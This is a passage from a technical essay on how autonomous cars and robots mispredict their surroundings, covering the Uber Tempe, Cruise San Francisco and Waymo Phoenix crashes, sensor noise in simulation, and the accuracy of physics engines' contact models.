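On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself along a test route at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was still more than 100 m away. The system reported no sensor faults, and it went on tracking her until the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

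| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drives on |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | Drives on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Drives on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and following the left lane | Drives on |
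| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Drives on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drives on |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The constant reclassification did so much damage because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its classification changed. It then treated the object as new, with a position but no known movement, and usually predicted that it would stay where it was. An object classified as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

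If the classification held, the software began to build a new history, but a very short one. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it had been treating the woman as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second. Judging by the lane widths in the Board's report, she covered roughly 9 m in the 5.6 seconds after the radar detected her, or 1.6 m/s, so she would have moved only 16 cm sideways in that tenth of a second. The software gave her the goal of a bicycle in a traffic lane and predicted that she would ride along it.

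Both predictions put her outside the car's lane, so for about four seconds driving on looked safe. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

The crude assumption used in the e-puck's simulation, that everything continues in a straight line, would probably have worked better. If the software had kept one second of her movement and extended it, then 4.6 seconds before impact it would have predicted that she would be in the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived. A speed error of 0.2 m/s would have shifted that prediction by about 0.9 m, which would still have placed her in the lane, since it was just over 4 m wide. The software could have made this prediction without classifying her as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

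Repeated sensing, which helped the e-pucks, made little difference here. Each round of sensing gave Uber's car a new position for her, but the software had to compare several positions to work out how she was moving, and it lost the earlier ones every time it changed her classification.

The error was partly in the motion model, since the Board found that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But the Board also explained that the software might predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian. With the correct classification and an unbroken history, the car might have predicted her path correctly, but this is not certain from the report.

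Uber later changed both parts, so that the software kept an object's history when its classification changed and treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the software classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash. The test wasn't independent, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the new software contained both.

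### The other causes in Tempe

Despite the wrong prediction, several other safeguards could have prevented the death by stopping or slowing the car, but each was missing or failed.

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that didn't exist. The delay also made the car slower to respond to real hazards.

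The car was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her, because the system also let deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking under this limit 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, so the car needed the correct prediction several seconds earlier.

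Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out the kind of error that had affected Uber's software.

The operator was the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. In a later test at the same spot in the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 m away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

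The Board therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The wrong prediction does not appear in the statement of probable cause. The Board regarded it as a foreseeable limitation of an experimental system and criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk.

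### San Francisco: a person under the car

The second crash, on 2 October 2023, involved an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove on for about 6 m with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

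Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings in that analysis with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's response. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also drew the engineering lessons that both reports had left out.

At first the car's picture of the road was accurate. It had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds and classified her correctly, and it rightly predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived. While she was still crossing the lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Koopman criticises accelerating on the basis of a confident prediction, because it leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens.

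The Cruise car had the information to anticipate part of this unexpected event. About 4.8 seconds before it hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the car's own plan, but did not check whether the other two might hit each other. The e-puck's simulator could model a collision between two robots other than the one choosing an action, but Cruise's planning check had no equivalent. The world model had the woman and the Nissan in the right places, so the error was in how the software modelled their interaction.

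The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The sensing error began within a second, when the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed about 6.5 m in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. After detecting something in the space ahead, the car sent braking and steering commands only in the last quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

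Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Exponent is more persuasive when it argues that a human driver with normal reaction times at night would probably have hit her too.

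### Why pulling over looked safe

After the impact, Cruise's software had to determine how the car should stop. It estimated the severity of a collision partly from what the car had hit and which side of the car was involved. It located the impact using tracking data from the moment before, when the woman was mostly hidden from the car's lidars. Only her raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

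The side collision led the car to pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic, whereas a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, started moving again a twentieth of a second later, and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

An error in Cruise's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even after a side collision it could have stayed where it was. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location as a stopping place. If the software had had either the woman's position or the map right, the car would apparently have stayed still.

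The car pulled over because of a fixed rule, and the public version of the analysis doesn't show whether it also tested the movement in simulation. The movement would probably have passed such a test, because the car's world model contained nobody under the car. The software briefly detected the woman's legs after the impact but never classified or tracked them.

Classification, which mattered so much in Tempe, made no difference at this stage. Cruise's software responded to a collision with any unclassified object as if it had hit a person, but it still needed the object's location.

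The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning abnormally. The left front wheel spun because the woman's body was resisting the movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the software treated this as a malfunction in the car and began to stop it. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m. The mismatch between the commanded and the actual movement was in fact evidence that the world model was wrong.

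Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should work out where everyone is before it moves, and should briefly wait for remote staff to look. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

The evidence is less independent than in Tempe. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) described Exponent as known for working with defendants and its analysis as heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The wrong collision location and the faulty map are fairly secure findings because they count against Cruise, which paid for the analysis. The claim that the first impact was unavoidable deserves more caution.

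Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the company acknowledged that after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground, its cars might pull over when they should stay still.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, reported a related fault to the regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A stopped or very slow car might stop detecting a person lying right beside it and start to drive. On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary Zoox car and fell next to it. The car then began to move, but didn't touch the rider. Zoox attributed this to the car's failure to detect a person at certain positions beside it, and updated the software in 270 vehicles.

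### Phoenix: a towed truck that two cars hit

Perfect tracking would not have prevented every crash. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds, and nobody was injured.

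Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's future motion. Waymo left the cause field blank and did not state outright that its cars had detected the pickup. But software has to detect a vehicle before it can predict where it will go, so the filing suggests that the pickup was in the cars' world model and that their model of its motion was wrong.

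Waymo said the fault arose when a towed vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following behind the vehicle towing it, but did not explain what path its software had predicted. The software may have expected the pickup to swing in behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear. If so, a better sensor would have measured the pickup's position more exactly, but the software would still have predicted the wrong path.

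The second collision suggests how one error can affect many cars. Two cars approached separately and hit the same vehicle minutes apart. If random sensor noise had caused the first collision, a second would have been less likely. A flawed motion model makes the same error whenever the same situation arises, and every car running that software has the same flaw. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles. Sensing errors can also be systematic, as with Uber's rule on discarded histories, so a repeated crash is only a clue to the cause.

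Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a similar prediction error more directly. In April 2025, one of the company's empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox attributed the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur when a robotaxi is travelling at over 40 mph and another car edges out of a driveway and then stops. The software might predict that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan around that movement.

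A path that avoids a car that keeps moving can lead straight into one that stops. This prediction can therefore lead to a crash, even though it seems cautious because it puts a moving car in the robotaxi's way. To plan for both possibilities, the robotaxi would have to slow down earlier or leave more room, and its software could do that only if it treated its prediction as uncertain.

### How often the error does no harm

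The systems in these crashes have very different safety records. By Waymo's own published comparisons, its cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which is a better record than readers might expect from the Phoenix case. That record applies only to Waymo. Uber's experimental car of 2018 was a different system with a human operator.

Driverless cars with a low crash rate can still have a specific, repeatable fault. In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls over incidents involving closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). California had banned robotaxis from freeways only days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

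The crash rate also doesn't measure the benefit of prediction. Waymo compares a whole driving system with human drivers, so the result includes the effects of its sensors, reaction times and choice of routes. The comparison doesn't show how the same cars would have done if they had only reacted to what was in front of them.

The crash record also can't show how often a car has a wrong picture of the road without crashing. If a car makes such an error p times per kilometre, and a fraction h of those errors end in a crash, the crash rate from this cause is p × h. Accident reports give only this product, so one crash every 10 million km could mean one error every 10 million km, each ending in a crash, or one error every 10 km, with one in a million ending in a crash.

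Judging by the Tempe crash, the number of harmless errors can be large. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The software had probably misjudged some of those pedestrians too, without consequences because the person waited, the car was far enough away or the operator braked. Uber's records for the previous 18 months listed 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. No test car had hit a pedestrian in any of them, so this fault was not apparent from the crash record.

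NHTSA examined Zoox cars that had braked too hard, in some cases because the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Such a mistake could itself create danger by making a rear-end collision more likely. NHTSA found that the company's cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. One of the four did not have to be reported under the federal crash-reporting order, so some collisions fall outside the official count.

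Measuring how often predictions fail requires comparing them with what happened next, including on uneventful drives. Blum and colleagues made this comparison using the e-pucks' recorded paths. Driverless car companies hold the equivalent logs, and outsiders have to rely on what they disclose. Waymo described the conditions for the Phoenix collisions as exceptionally rare. Zoox (2025) told the regulator that its two hard-braking faults had not recurred after 28 April 2024. Both statements may well be true, but neither filing includes the number of wrong predictions that ended without a crash.

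## The Khepera experiments: when simulated sensors differ from real ones

The Waymo cars in Phoenix probably located the towed pickup correctly but predicted the wrong path for it. Even when an internal simulation has every object's position and path right, it can fail if its virtual sensors detect more or less than the real ones would.

Researchers ran into this problem well before any robot carried its own simulator, when they developed control software in simulation and then moved it to a real robot. The classic case involves the Khepera, a robot much like the e-puck. It is round, 5.8 cm across, and has two wheels and eight infrared sensors.

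### From a ray to a reading

An infrared proximity sensor emits light and measures how much of it comes back. To imitate one, a simulator usually casts one or more rays, straight lines from the sensor into the simulated scene, and finds the distance to the first object each ray meets. It then uses a response curve to convert that distance into the number the real sensor would return, and adds a random error, called noise.

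The course material in EPFL's *Lab 7* (2022), from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, shows how the simulator Webots stores a response curve as a short table:

| Distance to object | Reading | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1000 | 0 |
| 0.1 m | 1000 | 10% |
| 0.2 m | 400 | 10% |
| 0.3 m | 50 | 10% |
| 0.37 m | 30 | 0 |

Webots interpolates between the rows of the table, so an object 25 cm away gives a reading of 225 with a typical error of about 22. Closer than 10 cm, the reading no longer changes with distance. EPFL warns students that the calibration behind such tables is often approximate.

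The simulated robot can miss an object even when the simulation has the object's position right. Rays have no width, so a thin object may stand between two of them. If a sensor has ten rays spread evenly over 180 degrees, neighbouring rays are 1.7 cm apart at a distance of 5 cm, and a pencil between them goes undetected, although the real sensor's light would fall on it. The simulated response curve can also be too weak. If an engineer measured it with dark cardboard and the robot faces a white wall, the simulated reading may stay below the level at which the controller turns the robot away.

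When a simulated robot fails to sense an object, the evaluator can misjudge an action as either unsafe or safe. If the simulated robot drives into a box it failed to sense, the contact model registers the collision and the evaluator rejects the action, even though the real robot would have swerved. This is a false-unsafe verdict. The opposite error can occur if the robot's path runs close to the box without touching it, with a hole on the other side of the path. The simulated robot drives straight past the box, so the evaluator accepts the action, but the real robot senses the box, swerves and falls into the hole. Sensors that are too weak can also make other simulated robots behave unrealistically, as with the simulated e-pucks that stayed stuck against walls.

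### A simulator built from measurements

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, partly because real sensors don't return clean readings. In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether careful measurement and the right amount of noise could prevent this. Their title is an early use of the term "reality gap" and may be its origin, though in the text they mostly write about the "correspondence" between behaviour in simulation and in reality.

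Other researchers had already tried to develop obstacle avoidance for a simulated Khepera, using a stored table of sampled sensor readings. The behaviour transferred badly until they continued the training on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that the samples had been too sparse. They instead wrote a formula for the infrared sensors and used their measurements to set its constants:

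I = Σ cos θ_i × (a/d_i² + b), summed over ten rays

where

- I is the sensor reading;
- d_i is the distance along ray i to the nearest object;
- θ_i is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, so that rays pointing sideways count for less;
- a and b are constants fitted to real readings, 3,515 and −91.4.

The paper doesn't state the unit of distance, but the robot's size suggests centimetres. If so, a ray pointing straight ahead contributes about 299 at 3 cm, 49 at 5 cm and nothing at 6.2 cm. The model left out the height of objects and differences between sensors. A separate, more complicated formula covered the sensors' second use, measuring the brightness of the surroundings.

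The researchers used artificial evolution to produce the controllers, which were small neural networks. A computer began with 64 random networks, scored them in simulation, and repeatedly replaced weaker ones with altered combinations of stronger ones. One task was to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything, in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The other was to drive towards a desk lamp. Each run tested 1,000 networks in two trials of 20 simulated seconds each, about 11 hours of simulated driving in total. For obstacle avoidance, a workstation of the time finished a run in about 40 minutes.

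The researchers repeated this at three levels of simulated noise: none, the spread they had observed in the real sensors and motors, and double that spread. With five runs for each task and level, they had 30 controllers to load onto the real Khepera.

### Why both too little and too much noise did harm

They scored each controller out of 10, once for how well it behaved in simulation and once for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one:

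| Mean score out of 10 | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance: quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Obstacle avoidance: match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking: quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Light seeking: match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

At every noise level, the researchers saw at least some resemblance between the real robots' behaviour and the simulation. Across both tasks, the match scored an average of 7.9 with observed noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the observed noise. A difference of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten controllers in each group. However, the scores are subjective, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the noise levels from the scorers.

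In a simulation without noise, one network learned to turn by exactly 90 degrees each time, which took the simulated robot repeatedly around the room and earned it a good score. The real Khepera turned by a different angle each time, so it drifted off this circuit. It also hit things on one side, because the network had never needed the sensors on that side in simulation and didn't use them.

Double noise caused a stranger failure in one network, which steered towards the lamp using two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive their wheels together. In simulation, the exaggerated noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so this rarely happened, and the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp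 and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The match between the network's simulated and real behaviour scored 2, the lowest of all 30.

So extra noise is not necessarily the cautious choice. Before the experiment, two of the three researchers had proposed that noise above the measured level might mask a simulator's other faults, since a controller that copes with the noise should also cope with small inaccuracies. They found only inconclusive support for this. Noise at the measured level did seem to make up for some missing detail, such as the differences between individual sensors.

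They also pointed out that the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots, but they still had trouble simulating how its infrared and brightness readings interfered with each other.

### What carries over to a robot that simulates as it drives

Jakobi and colleagues used their simulator to design controllers beforehand, not to evaluate actions while the robot was running. Their scores therefore can't show how often a robot would misjudge an action because its internal simulation had the wrong noise, or which noise level would lead to the fewest errors.

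Their explanation of the failures also applies, at least in part, to a robot that chooses actions by simulating them. Evolution tested 1,000 networks and kept those that scored well, including any that did so only because of the simulator's faults. A robot choosing among 30 candidate actions searches far less, but it also takes the one with the best simulated result, so it tends to pick actions that the simulator makes look better than they are.

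The problem with a noise-free simulator applies more directly to internal simulation. Without noise, every rollout of the same action ends the same way, while the real action could end in several. In EPFL's *Lab 7* assignment, a simulated e-puck drives into a V-shaped obstacle, first without sensor noise and then with moderate and very large amounts. In a perfect V, the sensor readings from the two sides can balance exactly and hold the robot in place, and a little noise can break the balance. An internal simulation without noise could therefore predict that another robot will stay in such a corner when the real one is about to drive out.

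With realistic noise, the robot has to simulate each action many times to detect an occasional failure. The dusty floor sensor in the hole example misses the edge on one approach in ten. A single noisy rollout would therefore show the fall only one time in ten, and the robot would approve the action the rest of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, it would have to simulate the same action 29 times. The e-puck could run only 30 rollouts per decision, shared among all its candidate actions.

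### Errors that come back in the same place

In the 1995 simulator, noise followed a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and many simulators still work this way. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, object that real sensor noise often isn't Gaussian, depends on the robot's situation and surroundings, and is correlated over time. They split the reality gap into parts and define the part due to sensing, the perception gap, as

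G = E[ D( O_sim(s), O_real(s) ) ]

where s is a true state of the robot and its surroundings, O_sim(s) and O_real(s) are the spreads of readings that the simulated and real sensors would give in that state, D measures how different the two spreads are, and E averages over the states that occur in reality. A virtual sensor that is right on average but has the wrong noise therefore still has a perception gap. They treat the resulting difference in how well a controller performs as a separate quantity, the performance gap, which can be small even when the perception gap is large.

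Correlation between sensor errors over time matters greatly for safety. Suppose a floor sensor takes ten readings a second and misses an edge in 10 per cent of them, and the robot has half a second to notice the edge and stop. If the misses are independent, all five readings will miss the edge on one approach in 100,000. If the misses happen because one floor surface in ten reflects badly, all five will miss it on one approach in ten. A simulator with the correct error rate but independent errors would therefore underestimate the chance of missing the edge by a factor of 10,000.

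Groups of real sensors also sometimes make highly correlated errors, as Meeden (1998) found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*. When she added shared as well as independent noise to a simulator, the evolved behaviour transferred better to reality. With independent noise alone, a simulated robot with three sensors facing the same wall may appear to have three independent chances of detecting it, when the real robot has little more than one.

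Recent measurements of lidars show this persistence. A lidar's laser beam has some width, and where it straddles the edge of an object, the sensor may report a point in the empty space between the object and the background. In *MVSim-LIO*, Gómez-Espinosa, Torres-Moreno and Blanco-Claraco (2026) studied these false points on real, stationary lidars. Of the beam directions that met an edge, 52 per cent on one lidar and 56 per cent on another never produced a false point. If false points had appeared at random, only 2 to 4 per cent of the directions would have produced none. The false points recurred in the same directions, so averaging repeated readings would not have removed them. On a moving robot, the beams keep meeting different edges, so the errors presumably persist for less time.

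The size of the ordinary noise also changed with the scene. On one of the lidars it grew from 6 mm for surfaces 1 to 2 m away to 21 mm at 16 to 32 m, so a fixed value would be wrong for either near or far surfaces. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues built these effects into a simulated lidar and checked it against five real ones. It matched them much more closely than a simulation with plain random noise did, but for surfaces almost parallel to the beam its noise was 48 to 61 mm, compared with 28 mm for one real lidar.

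They then tested how the extra realism affected eight configurations of software that works out a robot's position from lidar data. The realistic errors increased the position error by about a third for three configurations and by at most 16 per cent for the rest, compared with plain Gaussian noise. The effect was modest, but such software combines thousands of points, while a robot deciding whether a thin post stands in its way may have only a few.

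### Missing readings

Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in an image, also leave holes where they get no reading. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured the noise and holes from a camera mounted on a robot arm's wrist and reproduced them in a simulator. At the simulated arm's working distance, the typical error was only 0.19 mm, but 16.4 per cent of the image had no depth. A second camera, placed further away, had about 15 times as much noise and an eighth as many holes.

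The researchers trained neural networks to pick up a cube using colour and complete depth images, then tested them on depth images with holes at the wrist camera's rate. Two of the three types of network did worse than equivalents that used only colour, by 14 and 27 percentage points. The third lost 4 points, which could be chance. Noise at 20 times the measured level changed success by about one point at most. For these networks, it was therefore more important to simulate the holes than to match the noise.

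Training with the holes didn't solve the problem either, because the networks learned to ignore depth almost completely. All these tests took place in simulation, with holes that changed position in every frame. Real holes tend to stay on the same surfaces, and Rasool and colleagues caution that holes concentrated on the object to be grasped might have a different effect.

Simulating sensor faults can still help in other tasks. *DAWN* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, cites a study in which adding eight kinds of depth error to the training data raised the success rate by 56 percentage points.

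According to *PRISM* (2026), shiny surfaces such as metal and mirrors tend to produce missing sensor readings, while glass and clear plastic tend to produce wrong ones. If an internal simulation includes a glass door from a map, a simple simulated ray stops at the glass and the simulated robot brakes in time, but the real robot's sensor may measure the wall behind the door.

Ordinary cameras have faults that fast simulators often leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare, coloured fringes around objects, and the distortion that occurs when a moving camera records an image row by row.

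### Late readings

A reading can also be accurate but late. Real sensors take time to measure, and the robot takes more time to transmit and process the data, whereas simulators often deliver readings instantly. If a robot moves at 1.5 m/s and takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle, it travels 30 cm before it begins to brake. A simulated robot with instant sensors stops 30 cm sooner, so the simulation may show a near miss where the real robot would collide. An e-puck at top speed travels 2 cm during the same delay.

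Sensor delay affects an internal simulation in two ways, and each needs a different correction. First, old data make the rollout's starting positions out of date. The robot can reduce this sensing error by moving each object forward along its estimated path before the rollout begins. Second, readings would also arrive late during the rollout, so the simulator has to delay each virtual sensor reading by as long as the real one would take.

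### Checking a virtual sensor

Realistic graphics don't show that a simulated sensor is accurate. In *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield describes making his students turn off the animation and show him numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends comparing real and simulated sensor readings for the same state and measuring the total delay.

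A robot with an internal simulation could make part of this comparison continually. Each rollout starts with the simulated robot at the real robot's estimated position, so their sensor readings should match. If they don't, either the world model or the virtual sensor is wrong, but the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which. This check covers only the robot's present position, while the rollout's outcome also depends on what the sensors will detect further along. For example, a virtual floor sensor that cannot detect holes will match the real one until the robot reaches the edge of one.

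## Tossed cubes, a jumping robot and a can in a basket: when simulated collisions are wrong

A simulated robot can detect a wall and still drive through it if the contact model is faulty. A contact model can miss a collision, register one that never happened, or get the forces wrong. For a small wheeled robot that treats every touch as unsafe, only the first two faults matter. For a robot that pushes, carries or lands on things, the forces must also be right, because they determine whether a box tips over or a foot slips.

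### How a simulator computes a collision

A simulator's physics engine calculates motion and forces. It advances time in steps, often of a few thousandths of a second. In each step it finds pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch. To keep this search fast, it usually replaces each object with a set of convex pieces, which have no hollows. For each close pair, it records where the surfaces meet, which way they face and how far apart they are, with a negative distance for an overlap. It then calculates the contact forces and advances the simulation by one step.

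Contact forces are hard to calculate because they appear abruptly. Two solid objects push on each other only while they touch, so the equations of motion change form whenever a contact begins or ends. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, quotes an earlier comparison of contact solvers, which found that all of them compromise on accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

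The engine Drake makes contact spring-like. In the version that Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, tested, the force pushing two bodies apart is

f = k × δ × (1 + b × v)

where

- f is the force, which is zero if the bodies don't overlap and never pulls them together;
- δ is the depth of the overlap;
- v is the speed at which the overlap is deepening, negative when the bodies are separating;
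- k is the stiffness of the contact;
- b sets how much energy the contact absorbs.

With k = 10,800 N/m and b = 0.4 s/m, a 0.37 kg cube balanced on one corner sinks about a third of a millimetre into the table before the force supports its weight. If the cube hits the table and is still moving down at 1 m/s when it is 5 mm deep, the force is 76 N. At the same depth and speed on the way out, the force is 32 N. The contact returns less energy than it took in, so the cube bounces back more slowly than it arrived.

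MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robotics research, softens contact differently. It sets a target for how quickly an overlap should shrink, then computes forces that come close to that target while accounting for everything else acting on the bodies. Genesis, another simulator, follows the same convention, and its documentation, *Rigid constraint model*, compares the target to a damped spring that brings the overlap to zero over a chosen time. MuJoCo's default for this time is 20 ms, or five steps of 4 ms.

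The softening has side effects. For example, a simulated object cannot start to slide without also lifting very slightly. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, describes these effects as small and argues that real materials deform too, so a soft model can be more realistic. However, Acosta and colleagues cite reports of less realistic behaviour, such as objects gliding past each other at a distance.

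Bullet uses hard contacts, which allow either a gap or a force between two bodies but never both. When there are many contacts with friction, finding the exact forces can take too much computation to be practical. Bullet therefore adjusts the forces at one contact at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops after a set number of rounds. If it hasn't reached a solution by then, a spring-like correction pushes apart the bodies that still overlap. NVIDIA's PhysX also uses hard contacts and pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

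According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), engineers developed Bullet and PhysX mainly for games and animation, where motion has to look plausible, and developed MuJoCo and Drake for robotics. But Bullet did about as well as Drake when Acosta and colleagues compared them with real collisions, so a simulator's original purpose is a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Collisions that fall between two steps

A body moving at 5 m/s travels 2 cm in a 4 ms step. If the engine checks for overlaps only at the end of each step, a small body can be in front of a 1 cm thick wall at one check and behind it at the next, an error engineers call tunnelling. For a body of negligible size, the chance of this is one in two, because the wall is half as thick as the distance travelled in a step. The rollout then ends without a collision, and the evaluator approves an action that would drive a robot's arm into a thin shelf.

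An e-puck at full speed covers only 0.4 mm in 4 ms, so it would never skip a wall this way. But a robot with limited computing time for simulation may use longer steps. With steps of 50 ms, a simulated pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm between checks, enough to pass through a narrow post if the simulator treats the pedestrian as a point.

Halving the step to 2 ms would reduce the movement to 1 cm but double the computation. The alternative is continuous collision detection, in which the engine checks the whole path between two steps. In PhysX, users have to switch it on both for the whole scene and for the pairs of objects concerned, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. The manual for the game engine Unity describes the method as a safety net that doesn't always give physically accurate results, and suggests a smaller time step for users who need more precision.

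PhysX also puts a margin around each object, called the contact offset, so that it starts generating contact points before two bodies touch. By default, two objects' margins add up to 4 cm. A body moving at 5 m/s takes two steps to cross that distance, so the engine has a chance to detect the collision beforehand. NVIDIA still recommends keeping the margin small, because a large one slows the simulation and can cause other errors.

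### 550 tosses of a cube

Acosta and colleagues tested how well Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet reproduce real impacts, using recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Each simulation began from the cube's recorded position and motion, so there was almost no sensing error. The engines also treat free flight identically, so nearly all the remaining error came from their contact models.

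The researchers first gave each engine the best possible settings. A search program varied friction, stiffness and damping until the simulated tosses matched the real ones as closely as possible on average. These are the errors that remained:

| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error, share of the cube's width | 13.5% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
| Average position error | 1.4 cm | 2.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
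| Average rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Standard deviation of the rotation error | 20.0° | 21.4° | 20.2° |
| Best-fitting friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Acosta and colleagues consider this a good result, and it may be one for designing a controller. But a robot deciding whether it can safely push a glass to within 2 cm of a table's edge would need a more accurate simulation. The measure they minimised also averages over the whole recorded toss, so the errors in where the cube came to rest were probably larger.

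For all three engines, the standard deviation of the rotation error is close to the average error or above it, which suggests that many tosses matched closely and some went badly wrong. One reason is that the engines didn't reproduce the bounce accurately. The real cube left the table at about an eighth of its impact speed. Drake and Bullet produced less bounce than that, which usually made little difference, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one hopped and came to rest on a different face, so a tiny error at impact became a large one afterwards. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft and lasted too long, and the cube sank further into the table. The researchers found no setting that would improve MuJoCo's average error. All three engines predicted a few tosses badly, often those in which an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

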